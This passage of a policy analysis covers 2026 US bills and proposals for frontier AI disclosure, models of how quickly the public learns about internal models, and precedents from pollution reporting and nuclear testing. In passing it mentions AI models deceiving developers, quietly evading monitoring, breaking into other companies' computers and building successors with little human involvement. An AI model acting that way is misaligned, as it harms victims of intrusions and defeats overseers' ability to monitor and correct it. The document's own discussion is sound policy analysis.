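| Senators' transparency measure of September | Bill | Disclosures enforced by the Federal Trade Commission |
| House reporting measure of 25 June | Bill | Reports of dangerous capabilities |
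| American AI Security Act | Bill | National Security Agency access before release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Code, training data and weights on request |
| Anthropic's proposal | Draft by a company | Outside evaluators' reports of imminent danger |

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, however far it has advanced, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in frontier rules in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain while the parties share power.

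The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor could examine internal models long before a company sells them. But the government cannot enforce the accord, and hiring an auditor does not require a company to publish the auditor's findings.

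The FRONTIER Act would make several of these practices compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it on 23 July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its requirements vary with the developer's size. Companies training frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

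The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the draft would have required large developers to publish a plan covering decisions about internal and external deployment. The draft also defined a critical safety incident differently from the state laws. It did not require actual harm, but it also did not list a model's deception of its developer as an incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That definition would have weakened Google's argument that the Gemini break-ins did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm, but it might still have missed a model that quietly evaded monitoring.

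The FRONTIER Act could also remove protections, because it would take precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If the federal version lacked an equivalent of California's internal-use summaries, regulators could know less about private models than they do now.

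Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Her version would also widen incident reporting. Companies would have to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to develop new ones with few people involved. This addition is more relevant to hidden capability than anything else before Congress, because a model that builds its successor does so inside the company and may never go on sale. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

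The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline on 19 November, but the bill itself is still to come. Under the outline, the bill would set federal safety requirements, create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, and let states set stricter rules. Maloy said companies should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use". For internal models, the important detail will be whether the final text requires testing before a company's own staff use a model, since a model can do months of AI research before it reaches wide use.

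Two narrower bills focus on disclosure. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that two Democratic and two Republican senators wanted the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. PYMNTS (2026) reported in *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* that a House bill would require developers of frontier models to report the models' dangerous capabilities.

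The American AI Security Act would inform the government about unreleased models but could delay when the public learns about them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model, its safety tests and its training information before release. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could take another 30. If a company waited until a model was otherwise ready, a 60-day review would add about 2.5 points to the visibility gap at 15 points a year. The bill would not require a review of models that a company never intended to release.

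Anthropic has pitched a draft AI safety bill to US lawmakers, according to Politico's reporting in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, registered outside evaluators would periodically examine companies and their models. If an assessment revealed an imminent catastrophic danger, the evaluators would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing it. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend the model's development or internal use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

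### How much ever becomes public

If a large developer with offices in San Francisco and New York finishes training a model on 1 February 2027 and its staff start using it that day, regulators in both states should have a summary of the model's risks by the end of April, assuming the company reports quarterly and has assessed those risks. If the model then breaks into another company's computers on 1 April and the developer finds out on 1 May, the developer must tell New York by 4 May and California by 16 May, provided the break-in counts as a critical safety incident.

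The public has no right to see any of those reports. Starting on 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. This break-in would probably appear in the report due in January 2028, nine months after it happened. That report goes to the Legislature and the governor and contains only anonymised, combined information, so it would not identify the company or model responsible.

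If incidents were spread evenly over a year, the public would wait an average of about six months after the office's review for that report. That is more than twice the 84-day median for the incidents of 2026, and it excludes the time a company takes to discover what happened. The confidential reports could still help officials respond, but the annual report would inform the public more slowly than the victims, journalists and company blog posts it would supplement.

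If the developer releases its model on 1 September, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments by that date, seven months after its staff began using the model. It may redact details that would expose trade secrets or endanger security, as long as it explains the redactions where it safely can. If it never releases the model, neither state's law requires it to tell the public that the model exists. The laws then guarantee the public at most the company's general plan for handling internal risks, which need not name any model or give its test scores.

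Under the rules in force in December 2026, companies do not have to make public any of the model-specific information they must report about a purely internal model. The rules increase what regulators know, but before a release they barely raise A(t), the capability that announcements, leaks and incidents have revealed. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish its August warning about Astra or its figures on pretraining.

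Some confidential information could still get out. California's attorney general and its emergency office may pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the Legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and a legislator who read one might call a hearing. SB 53 does not list the summaries of internal-use risk among the documents they may pass on. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records, and California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Some of those records may appear in public filings, but judges can seal them, and a case can take years.

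## Whether disclosure would bring a political response forward

California's law sends most of the information it collects about internal models to officials, and New York's will do the same from January. Several researchers and campaigners want companies to tell the public more, and to do it before release. Whether that would bring a slowdown forward depends partly on how quickly the information arrives, which is easy to estimate, and partly on whether it alarms people, which is hard to estimate.

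### What people have proposed

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project has the most demanding list of disclosure measures. Once a company's models reached a set score on certain tests, the company would post a public leaderboard of its best internal results on every ability of interest. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it still used internally. It would also publish a safety case, a reasoned argument for why its systems do not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it online without prior approval. He wants companies to promise all this and governments to require it.

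People would learn from the leaderboard how capable the hidden models were, and the researchers might find out what those models do unprompted. Kokotajlo expects his measures to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases and looking for misalignment. He doesn't show how he got that range, but he also predicts that only a few dozen people would otherwise do this work, and 10,000 researchers would be several hundred times as many.

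He and Dean Ball had already published a shorter plan in *Time* in October 2024. They wanted companies to tell the public when a model in development first reached a major new capability, publish their safety cases and the goals they train models to follow, and protect whistleblowers. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes their view that transparency "is the key to making AI go well". Ball went on to advise the Trump White House, so the plan had support beyond people who want a slowdown.

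Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that companies should disclose capabilities closer to when they notice them, so that people have longer to prepare. Companies usually publish a system card no earlier than release day. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail what a report should contain. They define an internally deployed model by what it is used for, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. A model that customers can also buy still counts if the company's staff use it for that work. Their proposed disclosures fall into four categories.

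| Category | What the company would report | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their scores on coding and AI research tests, and their share of internal computing | Outsiders can judge how fast private models are improving | Rivals learn research plans and may race harder |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work unsteered, and how many changes to the training process an expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how much harm an internal accident could do | Rivals learn working methods, and high autonomy attracts criticism |
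| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, stress tests of safeguards, and results on tests for misalignment | Experts can find weaknesses | Details may help attackers get round the safeguards |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can judge whether internal rules are adequate | The company may examine itself less closely |

To address most of the risks, Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a high-level summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For companies that object to the whole list, they pick four questions to start with. One asks how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public models, which is close to asking a company to publish its own visibility gap. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. They prefer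 a separate report to a section in the system card, because companies publish system cards only when they release a model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, is most concerned with AI that helps build other AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on 26 October that ARI's new framework would give Washington a closer look at this work. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), explains how developers could report on it, borrowing from the rules for publicly traded companies. Developers would file quarterly reports, plus an extra one within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of their research AI does. The reports would include the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI output that a human checks.

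ARI proposes keeping these filings confidential. The public would see only summaries of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, and occasional government reports that combine the companies' data. ARI wants the filings to be mandatory because evidence about self-improving AI is now held by companies that have an incentive to keep it private.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data, mostly from capability tests, may not reflect how much research AI does in practice. They propose measuring that directly, along with whether human oversight keeps pace. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that companies publish information about these trends.

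### What two kinds of rule would do to the delay

In the earlier example, a four-month release lag and two points of dilution delayed the public's reaction by 5.6 months, and the private frontier overshot the alarming level by 7 points. Suppose that a law made companies publish the true scores of their best internal models every three months. A model that crossed the threshold the day after a report would stay hidden for three months, and one that crossed it the day before would stay hidden for a day. The average is 1.5 months. The scores would describe the model without its filters, so dilution would be zero. At 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month,

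delay = 1.5 + 0/1.25 = 1.5 months

overshoot = 1.25 × 1.5 ≈ 2 points.

The hazard rates from the same example (10% a year before the public reacts and 60% a year afterwards) let us calculate the chance that a slowdown starts before capability reaches the danger level.

| Rule | Average delay for the public | Overshoot | Chance of a slowdown in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5.6 months | 7 points | 31% |
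| Confidential quarterly reports | 5.6 months | 7 points | 31%, unless officials act |
| Public quarterly reports, with a month to prepare them | 2.5 months | About 3 points | 39% |
| Public quarterly reports, published at once | 1.5 months | About 2 points | 42% |
| Immediate publication of every score | None | None | 45% |

Quarterly public reports would undo about three quarters of the visibility gap's effect. They would matter more if progress were faster. If progress were 30 points a year, for example, they would raise the chance of a timely slowdown from 10% to 21%. If companies also had to publish any material change within four business days, as ARI proposes for its confidential filings, the delay in disclosure would usually be under a week. But each company would decide which changes were material.

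Confidential reports don't inform the public any sooner, so they help only if officials act on them. To match the 42% in the table, officials would have to bring about a slowdown at a rate of roughly 47% a year while the public knew nothing. That is nearly five times the rate before the threshold and not far below the rate for an alarmed public.

Officials' record in 2026 makes such a high rate doubtful. They had early access to several models and acted on it, but mainly by restricting who could use finished models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. More than two dozen organisations urged the White House to publish it, according to ARI. Voters can't punish officials for doing nothing if they don't know what the officials learned or what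 standard they applied.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a middle course. The government has long published the thresholds at which export rules require a product to be reviewed, such as a certain strength of encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. If officials did the same for AI and also announced when a model crossed a threshold, the public would find out quickly without seeing the tests. OpenAI's warning in August that Astra might be Critical for hacking worked in a similar way.

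### Reading about a model and using one

The calculation probably overstates the effect of disclosure, because it assumes that a published score alarms people as much as a released model would. Public concern about AI jumped after ChatGPT gave people a chatbot to try. Annenberg's surveys found no clear change in demand for regulation after the announcement of Mythos Preview, which most people could only read about.

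The two cases aren't a fair comparison, because by 2026 many people were already worried, and a second surprise may have less effect than a first. But there are other reasons to expect a weaker response to scores. People who don't know a test can't tell much from a score such as 62%, but they can judge an essay or a working program. Models also reach the maximum score on many tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for coding, but acknowledge that the best models may be close to the maximum on both. Scores are also easier to dismiss as company hype.

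Suppose that published scores raised the hazard rate to only 30% a year, and that a public release raised it to the full 60%. Quarterly reports would then raise the chance that a slowdown comes in time from 31% to 35%, less than half the gain in the table. Outside researchers with access to a model could increase that gain by describing in their own words what the model did.

Using AI may also reassure people, since heavy users were the least pessimistic group in the Annenberg survey. If companies block an ability, a published test result may be the only thing the public can react to before an accident.

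In one week of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published unusually detailed figures. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February, and that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering inside the company at any given time. OpenAI published its six unreported incidents. That same week, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence with prison terms of up to 20 years.

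The disclosures probably did not cause either step. A bill with criminal penalties usually takes more than a few days to write, and Amodei's call for pacing and an Anthropic researcher's resignation had already drawn attention. The figures could still have helped legislators make their case, but that is a smaller effect than the formula assumes.

### What happened when factories had to publish their pollution

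The closest precedent for a rule that only requires disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories must report each year how much of certain chemicals they release, but the inventory does not itself limit those releases. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures.

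Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied what happened when the first figures came out in 1989. He found that journalists wrote more about companies with larger releases. He also ran an event study, comparing the reporting companies' share prices on the day of publication with the prices that general market movements would predict. The shares fell by more than chance could explain. Both journalists and investors responded to the published figures without any new accident.

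Later research was less encouraging about the pollution itself. Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998) followed chemical companies through several years of reports and found that investors kept reacting to them. The companies that lost value cut releases at their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere, so the total hardly changed. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reported reductions with readings from government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, air quality had not improved as much as the reports implied.

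An AI company could respond in similar ways. If a rule covered only models above a certain size, the company could do sensitive work with several smaller ones. Charnock and colleagues' task-based definition would make that harder. False or flattering reports need a separate check, such as giving outsiders access to the models. METR has started to do this in a joint risk assessment, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models.

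The comparison is weakest on investors. High pollution figures threaten a company with lawsuits and clean-up costs, so its shares fall. A high capability score suggests future sales, so an AI company's shares might rise, and the disclosure rule would then reward faster development. Reports of incidents or unreviewed AI work are more like pollution figures. Pollution also affects identifiable towns, whose residents can complain to a nearby factory, while no town has a particular reason to worry about a model's score in hacking. The inventory's first figures were more than a year old when they appeared. Figures that old would be useless for AI, since at 15 points of progress a year the frontier would already have passed the danger level in the example.

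### Nuclear tests after 1963

Public pressure over a dangerous technology can fade when the work continues out of sight, as it did with nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Testing continued underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Yet the mass protests of the late 1950s and early 1960s faded, and most Americans stopped treating nuclear war as an urgent problem.

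*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) gives several explanations for the decline in antinuclear activism. The treaty made people think the danger had shrunk, and weapons they saw and read about less often felt less immediate. Government enthusiasm for nuclear power made atomic energy seem friendlier. The theory of deterrence, which says that each side's weapons keep the other from attacking, was complicated and comforting, so people left the subject to experts. The Vietnam War then occupied many activists. Boyer's evidence is historical and can't show how much each cause contributed, particularly since several arrived at about the same time.

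His account supports the hidden-frontier argument in one respect. Concern fell while arsenals became more dangerous, probably in part because the tests were no longer visible. But underground tests were less secret than an unreleased model can be. Governments announced many of them, and seismometers could detect large explosions abroad. People mostly stopped seeing the tests and fearing radioactive fallout, which had turned up in milk. They could still have learned about the weapons if they had wanted to. If the same is true of AI, publishing scores would give information to a public that has stopped looking for it.

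The comparison has two other problems. First, the treaty stopped most fallout, so it was partly reasonable for people to worry less, whereas a private AI model can still break into a hospital's or a bank's computers. Second, concern about nuclear weapons returned in the early 1980s, while the tests were still underground. New missiles and talk of fighting a nuclear war were enough to bring about a large movement for a freeze on new weapons. So hiding a technology can weaken political pressure for years without ruling it out.

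### Objections to publishing

Disclosure might push rivals to move faster. Charnock and colleagues see the greatest risk in figures on computing power, which they would give only to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements. If one company reported that it had moved much of its computing to internal AI research, others might feel forced to do the same. Kokotajlo answers that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. If he is wrong, the example gives a rough limit on the harm. Quarterly public reports would raise the chance of a timely slowdown from 31% to 42%. To cancel that gain, progress would have to speed up by about 40%, from 15 to about 21 points a year, which seems a lot for test scores to cause. If scores alarmed people only half as much as a release, a smaller increase would cancel the gain.

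Another worry is that reports would reveal secrets to rivals and foreign governments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants companies to publish the rules they train models to follow, evidence on how they manage risks, and information about who can use frontier abilities such as hacking. It says that information about the abilities themselves and about harmful incidents may need more careful handling, because the government might want "strategic ambiguity" for a while to give policymakers time to prepare. But CSET also warns that secrecy prevents the rest of society from responding and can make other countries suspicious.

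Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate the downside of disclosure. He expects China to find out anyway and argues that a safety case wouldn't help rivals move faster. That is true of most of what a safety case would contain, but not of a list of the exact tests that a safeguard failed, which companies would have good reason to redact. If a company also leaves its hacking scores out of the public version, though, dilution stays as large as before for hacking, the ability that alarmed officials most in 2026.

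Repeated reports might also dull attention, as repeated warnings do in *AI 2027*. Five companies reporting quarterly would publish 20 reports a year, most of them describing modest progress. The level trend in Pew's surveys since 2023 somewhat supports this worry. But investors in chemical companies kept reacting to pollution figures after the first year, perhaps because they could compare one year with the next.

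The political response would depend largely on how alarming the reports sound. Regularly published figures, like the monthly unemployment rate, aren't alarming in themselves, but people notice when they jump. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal that the length of a report should depend on how much the risk has grown since the last one. A company with little to report could mostly confirm its previous safety case, so a long report would be a sign that something had changed.

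The most troubling possibility is that companies would test less. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's concern that pressure to publish could discourage companies from looking closely at their own practices, since they can't disclose a problem they haven't found. California's rule on internal risk summaries already has this weakness. One remedy is to specify the tests, so that skipping one breaks the rule. ARI's August blueprint would have government examiners check whether companies had carried out their evaluations. Companies would be penalised for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

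That last protection covers only official penalties. A company that truthfully reported a dangerous model could still lose customers or face angry legislators. Keeping reports confidential would reduce companies' fear of these consequences and probably make the reports more honest, but it would also remove the political effect that could bring a slowdown forward. No rule can fully avoid this trade-off. Requiring companies to publish a few fixed scores and give the detailed findings only to regulators would preserve more candour than publishing everything.

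A faster response could also be worse. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues fear that a backlash against AI will produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. They still favour giving the public and the government more visibility into automated AI research, and preparing thresholds and responses in advance.

### Leaks and whistleblowers instead of a rule

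Employees can reveal a hidden model by speaking to journalists or officials, even without a disclosure rule. The main case is the Axios story of November 2026. If insiders began to worry in June, as Curran believes, the public heard five months later. In the example, a leak after five months raises the chance that a slowdown comes in time only from 31% to 32%. An earlier leak would raise it more, but the timing of leaks can't be planned.

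Leaks are also hard to check, as the Axios story showed, and a company can reply that a frightened employee has misunderstood a test. An employee who took documents would be more convincing but at greater personal risk. The law often offers little protection because whistleblower rules focus on illegal activity. Current and former employees make this complaint in an open letter quoted by CSET. Hiding a powerful model is usually legal, and CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* confirms that American companies have no general duty to disclose alarming abilities that have not yet caused concrete harm.

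CSET proposes a secure line for reporting to a government body that a company is breaking its own commitments or threatening national security. The proposal would protect people who use the line from retaliation and perhaps pay them, because speaking up can end a career. In September ARI urged the Senate to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has support from both parties. These measures would help most if the officials who receive the reports wanted to act. Kokotajlo expects the White House to side with a secret project and doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the President.

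The number of people who know is a further problem. Suppose that each of them has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.999^n.

If each insider independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month is about 39% with 500 insiders and about 3% with 30. Kokotajlo expects the number of insiders to shrink to a few dozen as AI takes over the research, so leaks would become rarer just as the models became more dangerous. The remaining insiders might be more alarmed and more willing to talk, but in this example each would have to be about 16 times as likely to leak to make up for the smaller number.

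A published report doesn't depend on one employee being willing to speak out, but employees can help keep it accurate. Transformer points out that protecting employees makes it more likely that someone will expose a deceptive company. A company that must publish its best internal score takes a bigger risk by lying if 30 people know the real score and any of them can safely tell a regulator.
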